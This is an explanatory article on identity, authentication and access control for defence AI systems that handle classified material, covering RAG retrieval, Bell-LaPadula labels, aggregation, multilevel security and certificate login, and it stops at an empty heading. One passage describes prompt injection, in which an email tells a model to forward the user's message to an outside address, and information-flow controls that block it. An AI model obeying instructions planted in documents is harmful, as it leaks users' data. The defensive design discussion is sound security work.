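# Identity, authentication and access control for defence AI systems that hold classified material

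## What a classified AI system holds and who can reach it

A classified defence AI system is software built around a large language model (a program that generates text in reply to written questions) and run on a network that holds state secrets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such systems to summarise reports, draft routine documents and search large collections of files. Access control for them means establishing who is asking, then deciding what the model may read and reveal on that person's behalf. The underlying rules date from paper files, when a clerk could hand over one folder and keep the next locked up. Much of the difficulty arises because a language model can mix the contents of many folders into one answer. Most public documents on the subject are American.

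### Levels, clearance and need-to-know

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, according to the harm that its disclosure could do to national security:

- Confidential: damage;
- Secret: serious damage;
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical data on equipment, is below these levels. It is not classified, but law or policy still keeps it from the public. The government runs separate networks for different levels, mainly NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret.

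A clearance is a formal finding that the government may trust a person with information up to a stated level. The holder also needs a work reason to see a particular piece of information, a requirement called need-to-know. For example, an officer with a Top Secret clearance who plans supply routes in the Pacific may not read a Top Secret report on an informant in another region. Some information also sits in a compartment, a named subset that requires separate permission on top of the clearance. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and collection methods. The military runs its most tightly held projects as special access programs, which work in much the same way.

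Each document carries a marking that gives its level, compartments and permitted recipients. Software that decides access depends on the machine-readable form of this marking, called the label. Labels are often wrong. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an August 2026 government notice to industry that attributes high error rates and frequent over-classification, among the hundreds of officials who may make initial classification decisions, to outdated tools. Josh Wallin of the think tank Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that too low a marking can expose a plan to an adversary, while too high a marking can keep information from allies who need it. In October 2026 the Department of Defense ordered that a small trial of an AI-backed system for managing classification decisions start within six months.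 Wallin thought automation could reduce mislabelling but could also produce mistakes faster.

Computer systems apply these rules in two separate steps. Authentication checks that a person, device or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation decides what that person or program may then read or do. A system can succeed at authentication and still fail at authorisation, for example by correctly identifying an analyst and then showing her a report that she has no right to see.

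Separate networks provide some access control, because a person without a Secret clearance cannot log in to SIPRNet. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, treats this separation as a reason to worry less about users who word prompts to extract forbidden material. That argument holds between classification levels but is weak within a level, where everyone on the network has the clearance and hardly anyone has a need to know most of what is there.

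Zero trust is a security design that addresses this gap. In older designs, a user who got inside the network could often reach much of what was connected to it. A zero-trust system checks every request, even those from inside the network, using available information about the user, the device, the data and the circumstances, and each approval covers only that request. An AI system therefore needs a separate check for each document it fetches and each request that one program makes of another, in addition to the check at login.

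### One question from login to log

Suppose a port logistics analyst with a Secret clearance asks an AI system on the Secret network why fuel deliveries to one port are running late. The Army and Marine Corps have publicly described the features of CamoGPT, a chatbot that the Army built and runs on both SIPRNet and NIPRNet, and it illustrates the parts of such a system.

A user logs in with a smart card or token, and an identity service confirms who she is and passes on facts about her, such as her clearance and unit. The service need not hold any intelligence reports, but its administrators can create accounts and change the facts on which every later access decision depends.

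The application, the page where she types, also stores documents. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), an official message to all units, lists CamoGPT's features, including persistent chat history, folders for conversations, and uploads of PDF, Word and text files. Tradewind AI, a Defense Department procurement site, also lists shared workspaces, where a user collects prompts and files and opens them to invited colleagues. Every upload creates a second copy of a document, outside the filing system that controlled the first. When ordinary users invite colleagues to a workspace, they are in effect deciding who can access its files. Unless the application compares each guest's permissions with the labels on the files, a colleague who could not open the original may read the copy.

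In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which CamoGPT uses, the application searches for relevant documents and places passages from them in the model's input before the model answers. The search runs on an index, which typically holds passages copied from the source documents and strings of numbers that represent their meaning. The search program often works through a service account, an account for software, whose read rights may be wider than those of any one user. If it searches with its own rights instead of the user's, an analyst's question about fuel at a port may retrieve a passage about a raid due to start there. Connecting an existing document collection to a model is now routine on unclassified systems. For example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), announced that its search tool for policy documents would move into the department's general AI platform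 in June 2026. The same arrangement is much more dangerous with intelligence reports than with policy documents, which pose little danger.

The model then receives her question, the retrieved passages and usually the earlier part of the conversation as a single input. Classified material can be in that input, in the caches where servers keep the results of recent computation for reuse, and in the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The Mack Institute points out that a model trained on classified information may base its responses on that information even when it does not recite it. CamoGPT's developers had avoided this risk as of 2025. One of them told Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, that the team trains no models and hosts published ones from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. But the department plans to train models on classified data, which would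 bring the risk back.

The system's output is a new document and needs its own marking. The highest marking among its sources may be too low, because a combination can be more sensitive than any of its parts. Wallin raised this concern about declassified papers, from which an adversary can piece together a secret that no single paper contains. A model that reads hundreds of passages for one answer can piece together such a secret even for a user who meant no harm.

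Finally, the system keeps a log of who asked, what it retrieved and what it answered. Investigators need this log, but a full one duplicates the classified text. The questions alone can also be revealing, since a sudden interest in one port suggests that something is about to happen there.

These places differ in how long they keep material and in who else can get at it:

| Where material can sit | How long it stays | Who can reach it, besides the person asking |
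|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the operator replaces or retrains the model | Every user of the model, indirectly, through its answers; engineers who handle the model files |
| Document index | Until the operator removes the passage from the index | Other users, through search; index administrators; any program that uses the service account |
| Current input and caches | Usually seconds to hours | Server administrators; screening software; other users, if a fault lets a cache serve more than one account |
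| Saved conversations, uploads and shared workspaces | Until the user or a retention rule deletes them | Invited colleagues; application administrators; connected tools |
| Logs | Often months or years | Security staff, auditors and log administrators |

### Administrators, vendor staff and other programs

Most of the people in the last column never ask the system a question. Some are privileged users, whose accounts can change the system or bypass its ordinary limits. There may be only a few of them, but they have a lot of power. The CamoGPT team that Comanse described in August 2025 had three service members and five contractors, all of whom contributed code to a tool with 75,000 users. Anyone who writes the code that filters documents can also remove the filter, by mistake or on purpose.

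The model maker's staff may also be present. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (a name the Department of Defense has also used since 2025) describes a cloud-only deployment with the company's own safety software and cleared OpenAI personnel "in the loop". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* adds that the arrangement includes running and updating classifiers (programs that screen text for forbidden uses) and that cleared engineers will work alongside the government. Because a classifier processes the text it screens, the people who maintain it have a different need-to-know from the analyst's, which covers at least test examples and perhaps some view of real traffic.

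When the department introduced its general AI platform, some employees worried that the information they typed in might inform the vendors' commercial models, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, a commentary from the Special Operations Association of America.

An AI system may also connect to other programs. CamoGPT lets users define tools that the model can call to carry out a task, and each tool may read or change data elsewhere. An AI agent works through several steps by itself, and anything it can open is in practice part of what the AI system holds.

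### Usefulness against secrecy

A model's usefulness is roughly proportional to what it can read, but secrecy rules limit what each reader may see. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to being unable to build agents, connect other software to the department's platform or use the model inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate about unclassified work, and other staff say they have built agents on the same platform. Still, most of the capabilities the official lacked depend on the model having permission to read more material.

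Permission to read a user's inbox is hard to give to an AI assistant. On a classified network, the inbox may hold messages from several offices and compartments, all of which its owner is allowed to read. An assistant that drafts a reply from the whole inbox can include a sentence from one compartment in a message to someone in another, when the owner might have noticed the sentence and left it out.

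Secrecy also hampers operations, and defence leaders complain about it. According to the memorandum that ordered the classification trial, quoted by Lawrence, incorrect classification is "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning separate stores that other offices cannot search. Classified networks also have few tools. TechTarget reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, got a language model onto SIPRNet early, and quotes one of the command's officials comparing work on a classified network to work in "a barren wasteland".

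An operator can let the system read widely and filter its sources for each user, but then one failure in the filter exposes a great deal. Alternatively, the operator can limit the collection to material that every user may read and accept poorer answers. Doubts about how a tool handles data can also end its use. The Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot for unclassified work with about 700,000 users across the department. The SOAA commentary attributes the block to concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance". The tool closed at the end of 2025.

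### Deployments in late 2026

The department assigns cloud services an Impact Level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 is the highest rating for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). IL6 covers information up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

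GenAI.mil, by far the largest deployment, is unclassified. The department opened it in December 2025 to its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors, and it offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, all at IL5. Its use has grown fast, though officials' figures do not agree. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, says 1.3 million people had used it. On 22 September a senior official, James Mazol, gave a figure of 1.7 million, of whom about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Graham (2026) reported a higher figure a day or so later, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The platform's total users cannot be fewer than its users in a single week, so the officials' figures either dated from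 different times or counted users differently.

CamoGPT has been available on the Secret network (SIPRNet) since 2024. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that the Army is keeping it as a research platform alongside a newer service with more than 23 commercial models. In its 2025 announcement of that service, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, the U.S. Army promised versions for SIPRNet and higher networks within weeks.

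The companies with the most capable models are also moving onto classified networks directly. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to use their models at IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense found that some were still settling their contracts. The department did not say when the models would be available. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting software for the military. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that the models be available for all lawful purposes and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

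By 10 September 2026 about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other vendors, including everything on Maven. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters including Vincent that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. Changing vendors replaces the weights and brings in new cleared staff and screening software. The index, the saved conversations and the logs can stay where they are, but somebody has to make sure that the old vendor's accounts can no longer be used to open them. Using several vendors at once means more outside engineers to clear and more connections to check.

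GenAI.mil has apparently not reached a classified network. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, said in the spring that the plan was to extend it to IL6 and IL7 for anyone with the department's standard smart card. In September, Mazol still described the spread of such models to SIPRNet, JWICS and the special access programs as a future step, and there seems to have been no announcement of a classified GenAI.mil by early December.

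## Writing the access rule and separating classification levels

Before a platform such as GenAI.mil can serve the Secret and Top Secret networks, its operators need an access rule precise enough for software to apply to every document and every answer. Two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the best-known such rule, the Bell-LaPadula model, in the early 1970s. It governs which documents a user may read and where a program may put what it has read. It expresses need-to-know only coarsely, so current designs add conditions about a user's duties, nationality and equipment.

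### The Bell-LaPadula model

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, treated a security compromise as access to information by someone with the wrong clearance or no need-to-know. Their model divides a computer into subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and objects, such as files. Each subject and object has a label with a level and a set of compartments, for example (Top Secret, {A}). The levels are ordered from Unclassified up to Top Secret, while the compartments have no order.

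One label dominates another when both of these conditions hold:

- its level is at least as high as the other's;
- its set of compartments includes every compartment in the other's set.

In symbols, (L1, C1) dominates (L2, C2) if and only if L1 ≥ L2 and C2 ⊆ C1.

Suppose that compartment A covers satellite images, B covers intercepted messages and C covers a submarine operation. A user whose label is (Top Secret, {A, B}) asks for three documents:

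| Document's label | Is her level high enough? | Does she have every compartment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Secret, {}) | Yes | Yes, the document has none | She may read it |
| (Top Secret, {A}) | Yes | Yes | She may read it |
| (Top Secret, {C}) | Yes | No, she lacks C | She may not read it |

The model has two main rules:

- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
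- **No writing down.** A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's.

People with a Secret clearance write unclassified documents all the time, but the rule bans the programs they use from writing down because a program can leak what it reads. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the example of a private file that Tom lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Tom's restrictions on the original don't apply to the copy. If the file is Secret and Harry has no clearance, the ban on writing down prevents this leak, because a program that can read Secret files can only write to files at Secret or above.

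The ban therefore applies to programs, not people. A user with a Secret clearance who wants to write an unclassified document logs in at the Unclassified level, and the programs she runs in that session cannot open Secret files.

A language model has much the same weakness as Harry's editor. In an attack called prompt injection, text in a document redirects the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the user's top message to an outside address. A model in a Secret session might follow that instruction, but a system that enforces the ban on writing down would not deliver the message to an unclassified address.

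Bell and LaPadula proved that each of the model's ten operations, such as granting write access or creating a file, preserves both rules, so a system that starts in a secure state stays in one. Cristiá and Rossi (2020) later automated the proofs completely in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*. The guarantee depends on correct labels and doesn't cover covert channels, which pass information through something not designed for communication. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program uses large amounts of memory, and an Unclassified program measures how much is left. If several classification levels share an AI server, response times could leak information in a similar way.

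### Marking the model's answer

Dominance also gives a way to mark an answer that draws on several documents. The answer takes the least label that dominates every input's label, which is the highest level among them with all of their compartments. An answer from the first two documents in the table is marked (Top Secret, {A}). The combined label can be stricter than any source's label, as when (Top Secret, {A}) and (Secret, {B}) combine into (Top Secret, {A, B}).

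If the system had also given the model the document at (Top Secret, {C}), the answer would have been labelled (Top Secret, {A, C}) and the user could not have seen any of it. Systems therefore need to filter the document index for each user before the model reads anything.

This way of marking assumes that information flowed from an input to an output wherever it could have. Sandhu argues that a designer who does not know what the program does must assume this. The assumption suits language models because it is hard to tell which passages in the input shaped a given sentence. Recent designs for AI agents also make it. In *ACE* (2025), a security architecture for apps built on language models, inputs "contaminate" the output and restrict its later use. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between questions, combines the labels of a step's inputs and checks each item again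 before display.

Giving an answer the marking of its strictest source can lead to over-classification. Suppose one passage in a hundred has a stricter marking than the rest, and the search picks passages independently of their markings. An answer that uses 20 passages then has an 18% chance of including at least one strict passage (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 100 passages, the chance is 63%. One sentence about a satellite image can stop an otherwise routine answer about fuel from reaching the supply officers who need it.

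Long conversations make this worse, because earlier passages stay in the model's input and the label does not come down once it has risen. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on agents that follow such rules, notes that an agent's label "can quickly become too restrictive". *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its own system, reading more material cannot clear such a block. Someone has to authorise the release, or approved software has to remove the sensitive content or determine an unknown label.

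An answer may also be labelled with a combination of compartments that hardly anyone holds. Sandhu describes a set of labels from common military practice with four levels and eight categories (an older word for the parts of a compartment). These allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but only 21 were in use, and none except the top label combined more than three categories. A model that searches everything its user may read could easily produce an answer that combines five categories, which few of the user's colleagues could open.

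Marking each passage separately is probably the simplest remedy. American classified documents already carry a portion mark on each paragraph. If the index stores that mark with the text, the model can use an unclassified paragraph from a Top Secret report without raising the answer's classification level.

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, go further and keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In their tests with an AI agent, this produced a less restrictive label than a baseline that used the model's introspection to predict the label in more than 85% of cases. With classified material, a wrong estimate of which inputs mattered could leave secret content under a low marking, so the method is better suited to proposing a marking for a human to check than to setting one.

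Another approach is to keep sensitive reading out of the main conversation. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, stores restricted results where the main model cannot access them. A separate model, which has no tools, extracts short answers in a fixed format. On a public set of test tasks, with security rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Kravchenko and colleagues open a temporary branch of the conversation for the sensitive reading and discard it afterwards. Their system kept between 64% and 91% of its usefulness across tests of agent security and office work. None of these tests resembles a collection with hundreds of compartments. A yes or no extracted from a Top Secret report also remains Top Secret unless somebody approves its release, so these methods mainly keep the rest of the conversation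 usable.

### When harmless items combine

An answer's label can also be too low because of aggregation, in which harmless items combine into a sensitive one. Fuel orders, cancelled leave and a port's berth schedule may each be unclassified, but together they can show when a force will sail. An answer that combines them would still be labelled Unclassified, because that is the least label that dominates all three.

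The error comes from one of computer scientist Dorothy Denning's axioms for information flow, which Sandhu sets out. The axiom assumes that a reader who may receive information from source A and from source B may also receive the two combined. This assumption fails in cases of aggregation, where the reader may receive each separately but not the combination.

US Executive Order 13526, from 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the items do not reveal individually and that meets the standard for classification. A whole document may therefore have a higher marking than any of its paragraphs. Storing only the portion marks in a search index helps avoid over-classification, but it loses the document's higher marking and makes aggregation harder to detect. The index should keep both markings, and the system should apply the document's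 marking when an answer draws on several of its paragraphs.

Software can detect a dangerous combination of facts only if somebody has written a rule for it, for example that a unit's name, destination and departure date are Secret when they appear together. Security classification guides, which list the sensitive facts about a programme, contain some rules of this kind. The system also has to check for these combinations across separate answers, because a user could ask for the destination on Monday and the date on Tuesday.

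The amount of material also affects how sensitive it is. A government might be willing to publish any one of its satellite photographs but not the whole collection, which would show what the satellites can do and what interested the analysts. There seems to be no general way to calculate when a collection becomes sensitive, so a person still has to judge the sensitivity of answers that combine a lot of material.

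### Adding need-to-know with attributes

The example of Tom, Dick and Harry also shows the limits of clearance. If Harry has a Secret clearance too, he can read the editor's copy, because it has the same label as the original and his label dominates it. Most people on a Secret network are in Harry's position for most of its files.

An organisation could create a compartment for every project, but it would then have to formally admit and remove each member, and the number of possible labels doubles with each new compartment. Compartments also cannot express conditions that change from hour to hour, such as a user's location.

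Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the user, the document, the action and the circumstances. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a standard guide to it in 2014. For a port logistics analyst, a rule might allow reading only if all of these are true:

- her label dominates the document's label;
- her current duty or project matches one listed for the document;
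- the document's release marking covers her nationality;
- she is in a building approved for that level;
- she is using a government computer with current security updates.

The same analyst could then read a port report at her desk but not from a hotel, and would lose access when she moved to another job. The rule can also treat actions differently, for example by letting her read a report but not export it.

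This flexibility makes the rule harder to check. Bell-LaPadula needs one comparison of levels and one of compartments. A rule with seven attributes, each with five possible values, has 78,125 combinations, and a mistake may affect only a few of them. In *enclawed*, a paper on a security framework for AI assistants, Metere (2026) rejects attributes as the main rule and argues that they are harder to verify formally and tend to drift over time. The framework applies Bell-LaPadula first and uses attributes only for compartments and release markings. That order makes sense for classified systems generally, because an error in a project list then cannot expose a document above the reader's clearance.

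### Deciding and enforcing

Security designers usually separate the component that decides on a request from the component that carries out the decision. A policy decision point holds the rules. A policy enforcement point sits in front of the data and can block access. A request goes through four steps:

1. A program asks for a document on the analyst's behalf, and the enforcement point intercepts the request.
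2. The enforcement point sends the decision point the identity of the user, the document and the action.
3. The decision point looks up the relevant attributes, applies the rules and replies with "permit" or "deny".
4. The enforcement point releases or withholds the document and records the result.

With this arrangement, an organisation can change a rule once for all its applications. An AI system needs several enforcement points, because documents can leave through the search program, shared workspaces, exports and connected tools. If a new tool reaches the data without going through an enforcement point, the rules have no effect on it.

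The decisions are only as good as the labels and attributes, which come from many different offices:

| Information | Who usually maintains it | What happens if it is stale or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document label | The author or a classification official | Too low a label exposes the document; too high a label hides it from people who need it |
| Clearance | The personnel security office | A person whose clearance has ended can keep reading |
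| Compartments | The security officer of each programme | Former team members keep their access |
| Duty and project | The user's unit or the project manager | A transferred analyst can still read about her old region but not her new one |
| Nationality | The personnel office | A foreign exchange officer may see documents meant only for Americans |
| Place | Building or network managers | The system may treat a remote session as if it were inside a secure building |
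| Device | The IT department | A computer with a known security flaw still passes the check |

Duty and project are likely to be the least reliable of these attributes, because they change often and a manager has little reason to report that someone has left. An expiry date on each project assignment helps, because the manager then has to renew the assignment to keep the access. Enforcement points also tend to store recent decisions to save time, so a withdrawn permission can keep working until the stored decision expires.

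Unlabelled items need their own rule. The system that Kravchenko and colleagues built treats an unlabelled item as unknown and lets it move through intermediate steps, but blocks any sensitive action that depends on the missing label until an approved process supplies one. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool that tracks labels for AI agents, uses a default label from its settings when an agent does not track labels itself. An operator could also give unlabelled files a default label, which is simpler to run, but on a classified network the default would have to be high. Because old collections contain many poorly marked files, a high default could hide much of the archive. An operator would do better to label the most useful collections before connecting the model to them.

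### Three ways to serve several levels

An organisation that works at several classification levels can give each network its own copy of the AI system. It can also run one system whose users are all cleared for the highest level it holds, an arrangement called system high. Or it can run a multilevel system, whose users have different clearances. According to the Department of Defense definition in *Multilevel Security Models*, such a system stores and processes information of different sensitivities together and prevents users from accessing information for which they lack clearance, authorisation or need to know.

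| | One copy per network | One system-high system | One shared multilevel system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone cleared for that network | Only people cleared to the highest level | People with different clearances |
| What separates the levels | Separate hardware and networks | Nothing inside the system; the clearance requirement keeps others out | Labels and software |
| Marking of answers | No higher than the network's level | The highest level, until somebody reviews them | Calculated for each answer |
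| Main cost | Duplicate hardware, indexes and staff | Excludes most potential users | Very difficult to build and approve |
| Worst result of a filtering error | A cleared user sees something without need-to-know | The same, across a larger collection | A user sees material above their clearance |

CamoGPT has a separate copy on each network. Published models suit this arrangement because an operator can install the same weights on every network. But the weights of a model trained on Top Secret reports need a Top Secret label, so the operator can no longer copy them to the Secret network. Some designs would limit this problem by using separate adapters for each compartment.

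Separate copies, each in effect a small system-high system, also divide the information. The copy on the Secret network has no access to a Top Secret report that contradicts its answer, and a Top Secret analyst has to wait for someone to copy unclassified data up to the Top Secret network.

Multilevel systems are meant to remove this duplication, and the United States spent billions of dollars on research into them between about 1980 and 2005. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* notes that "multi-level security" refers to both a goal and a well-known mechanism that is supposed to achieve it, "more or less". In practice, labels tended to rise until files ended up in compartments that few people could open. Designers then exempted more and more programs from the rules, and each exempt program added a possible point of failure.

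Britain had a similar experience. In 1989 the Royal Air Force began a £500 million project for an inventory system that would cover ordinary supplies and nuclear weapons at different classification levels. Its builders used two databases joined by a one-way link. After the Cold War little of the Secret data still changed, and the air force eventually stored it on a CD kept in a safe.

A multilevel AI system would be even harder to approve because the software that runs a large model is huge, changes every few weeks, and shares memory among users to save money. Metere's framework avoids the hardest part of the problem by assuming a single user who holds the organisation's highest clearance.

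Designers of a shared system also have to decide what it tells users about information they may not see. Suppose a ship is carrying a secret cargo and a planner without the right clearance asks whether the ship is free. American designers of multilevel databases favoured a cover story, such as a false but harmless cargo. British designers preferred the reply "classified", which is simpler but reveals that there is something to hide. An AI system that only filters out documents the planner may not see does neither, so it finds no cargo and may report without any caveat that the ship is free. Keeping a separate copy of the system at each classification level leads to the same problem. With either design, someone with access to the higher level needs to check any answer that affects real movements.

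For most defence users, the safest choice at present is to run a separate copy of the AI system on each network, with attribute checks inside each copy. A small error in those checks is then less likely to become a serious one. This takes more hardware, but a leak between classification levels would be worse than the added expense.

### Moving information between networks

Separate networks still have to exchange information. A cross-domain solution is equipment that controls access or transfers between networks at different classification levels. Some products only let a person view several networks from one desk, while others move files and messages. In the United States, a National Security Agency office sets requirements for these products and keeps a list of approved ones.

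Bell-LaPadula allows information to move upwards, so the main danger in that direction is malicious content. A data diode, hardware that passes data in one direction only, prevents anything from coming back, including confirmation that a file arrived. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump that allows confirmations but varies their timing at random, so that a hostile program on the higher network can signal very little through them.

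Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a pattern for importing data safely. The sender's side converts a file into a simpler format, a one-way link carries it across, and the receiving side verifies its structure before anyone opens it. Conversion can remove hidden code from a document but doesn't change the wording, so a sentence written to mislead a language model would pass through and could enter the index on the higher network. Operators should therefore label imported text by its origin, so that the system can treat it as less trustworthy than the organisation's own reports.

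Moving information to a lower classification level breaks the ban on writing down. Sandhu treats transfers through a sanitising process as exceptions to the normal rules, so the model does not prove that they are safe. The equipment for these transfers, often called a guard, typically checks the file's label, searches for forbidden terms, removes hidden data such as earlier edits, and may hold the file for a human reviewer.

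Guards work best on rigid formats. In a ship's position report, a guard can test the latitude, longitude and time against exact limits. An AI system's answer is free text, which is much harder to inspect. A summary can reveal the subject of a secret report without repeating any of its forbidden terms. A model could convert a report into a fixed format before the transfer, but someone would still have to check that the contents of each field are releasable.

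AI also gives reviewers more documents to check, because an analyst can now draft in minutes what once took a day. A tired reviewer may approve them too easily. The approval process in *APPA* limits the damage from one bad decision because each approval covers one exact action and leaves the labels unchanged. Neither the user nor the model can reuse it for a later message.

### Releasing information to allies

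The third part of the label controls release to allies by stating which countries' nationals may read the document. The American marking NOFORN excludes all foreign nationals. REL TO USA, GBR allows release to the United States and Britain, and FVEY stands for the Five Eyes partners, which also include Australia, Canada and New Zealand. If a document has no release marking, a foreign disclosure officer has to decide whether it can be released.

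Sets of readers combine in the opposite way from compartments. Costa and colleagues represent a document's label as the set of people who may read it, and combine two labels by keeping only the people in both sets. The same method works for countries. The full label of an answer is then:

(highest level, all compartments of the sources, countries common to every source)

Suppose one report is releasable to the United States, Britain and Australia, and another to the United States, Britain and Canada. An answer that draws on both is releasable only to the United States and Britain. If the model adds one NOFORN sentence about fuel stocks, the answer can go only to Americans, and a British officer at the same port cannot have it. An answer that combined a UK Eyes Only source with a NOFORN source could not be released to anyone.

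Before searching, the system should usually ask the user who will read the answer. It can then retrieve only passages that every intended reader is allowed to see. The answer may be less complete, but nobody has to work out afterwards which sentences came from the American-only source. If the user also needs the complete answer, she can ask again in a separate conversation.

Countries that share intelligence generally expect the recipient to ask before passing it on. If an American AI system summarises a British report, the United States may therefore need British consent before sharing the summary with Canada. The system has to record each answer's sources and their owners, because a summary often doesn't show where its facts came from.

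NATO has its own levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, and two standards for machine-readable labels. STANAG 4774 defines the format of the label, and STANAG 4778 defines how software binds it to a file. STANAG 4774 distinguishes restrictive categories, such as compartments, for which a reader needs every value listed, from permissive ones, such as lists of countries, for which a single value is enough. Software that follows the standard can therefore combine two labels by keeping all the compartments from both and only the countries that appear on both.

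Group names such as "NATO" need care because membership changes. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. If software replaced "NATO" with a list of member countries when it labelled a document in 2022, the system will refuse a Swedish officer today. If the software looks up the members at each request, she will pass the nationality check. The policy owner has to choose between these methods for each type of document, since some originators may not have intended to include future members.

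National classification levels do not match exactly either. Britain has used only Official, Secret and Top Secret since 2014, so it has no direct equivalent of the American level Confidential. A British system that imports an American Confidential report has to assign it a British level, and the cautious choice is Secret. If the system then uses that report in an answer for an American colleague, the information goes back to the United States marked one level higher than the original.

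## Verifying the person who logs in

Checking a document's label against a user's clearance, compartments and nationality is useful only if the system has identified the user correctly. If a stranger is using an officer's account, an AI system may show the stranger every document the officer is allowed to see. The Department of Defense relies mainly on public key infrastructure (PKI), in which each user carries a card or token that holds a private key. The user proves that they have the key without revealing it.

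### Certificate login step by step

Suppose the port logistics analyst wants to ask an AI system on SIPRNet about late fuel deliveries. The first two steps below happen once, before she receives access, and the rest happen at each login:

1. An official compares her with identity documents and personnel records. This is identity proofing.
2. She receives a token with a chip. The chip holds a private key and a certificate, which contains her identifier and the matching public key. A certification authority, a service whose signature the network accepts, has signed the certificate.
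3. She inserts the token and types a PIN. This unlocks the private key, so a thief would need both the token and the PIN.
4. The network sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs it with the private key and returns the signature.
5. The network checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that an approved authority issued the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
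6. The network finds the account that matches her identifier and opens a session.

The chip signs the challenge r by computing s = Sign(private key, r), and the network accepts the login only if Verify(public key, r, s) succeeds. The private key stays on the chip. Each login uses a different challenge, so an eavesdropper who records one signature cannot reuse it.

Revocation matters because a certificate can remain genuine and unexpired after its owner has lost the token or left her job. The department publishes lists of revoked certificates and runs an online service that reports the status of a single certificate. A server can store a list and use it without a connection, but it will miss any certificate revoked since the last download.

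Many applications leave these steps to an identity provider, a central login service. It authenticates the user and sends the application an assertion, which is a signed statement of who she is. The Department of Defense's *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023) allows an application to rely on an assertion only if it can determine that the original login was strong enough, for example because the assertion states which login method was used. The AI application then typically keeps its own session open so that the user does not have to enter her PIN for every question.

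### The Common Access Card and the Secret token

The Common Access Card (CAC) is the Department of Defense's standard smart card. The department's policy instruction *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023) makes it the main credential for NIPRNet and other unclassified networks. SIPRNet and the department's other Secret networks use a separate hardware token, which belongs to the public key infrastructure for national security systems. Both the card and the token carry certificates for logging in, signing documents and encrypting email. Because the two are separate, someone who steals the analyst's CAC and learns its PIN still cannot log in to the AI system on the Secret network.

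Administrators of Secret systems use a separate token that holds only a login certificate for their administrator accounts. An administrator who also asks the AI system ordinary questions therefore has two tokens and two accounts.

Some accounts belong to a role, such as watch officer. The instruction allows only one person at a time to hold a role token and requires a sign-out record. An AI system's log might show only that "the watch officer" asked about a port, so investigators would need the sign-out record to find out who asked.

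Officers from the other Five Eyes countries may receive a Secret token while serving on exchange with American units, but only for material releasable to those countries. Foreign liaison officers, who represent their own governments, cannot receive one.

Much less is public about login on Top Secret networks. Both instructions exclude systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, which fall under the Director of National Intelligence, and special access programs, which have their own chief information officer. In September 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked companies about modernising identity services across its classified and unclassified networks. *DIA Issues RFI for Planned ICAM Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the work includes authentication, issuing credentials and controlling privileged access. These are the same functions as at lower classification levels,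 and certificates are probably part of the login, but the notice does not specify which tokens people use or how long their sessions last.

### The October 2025 memorandum

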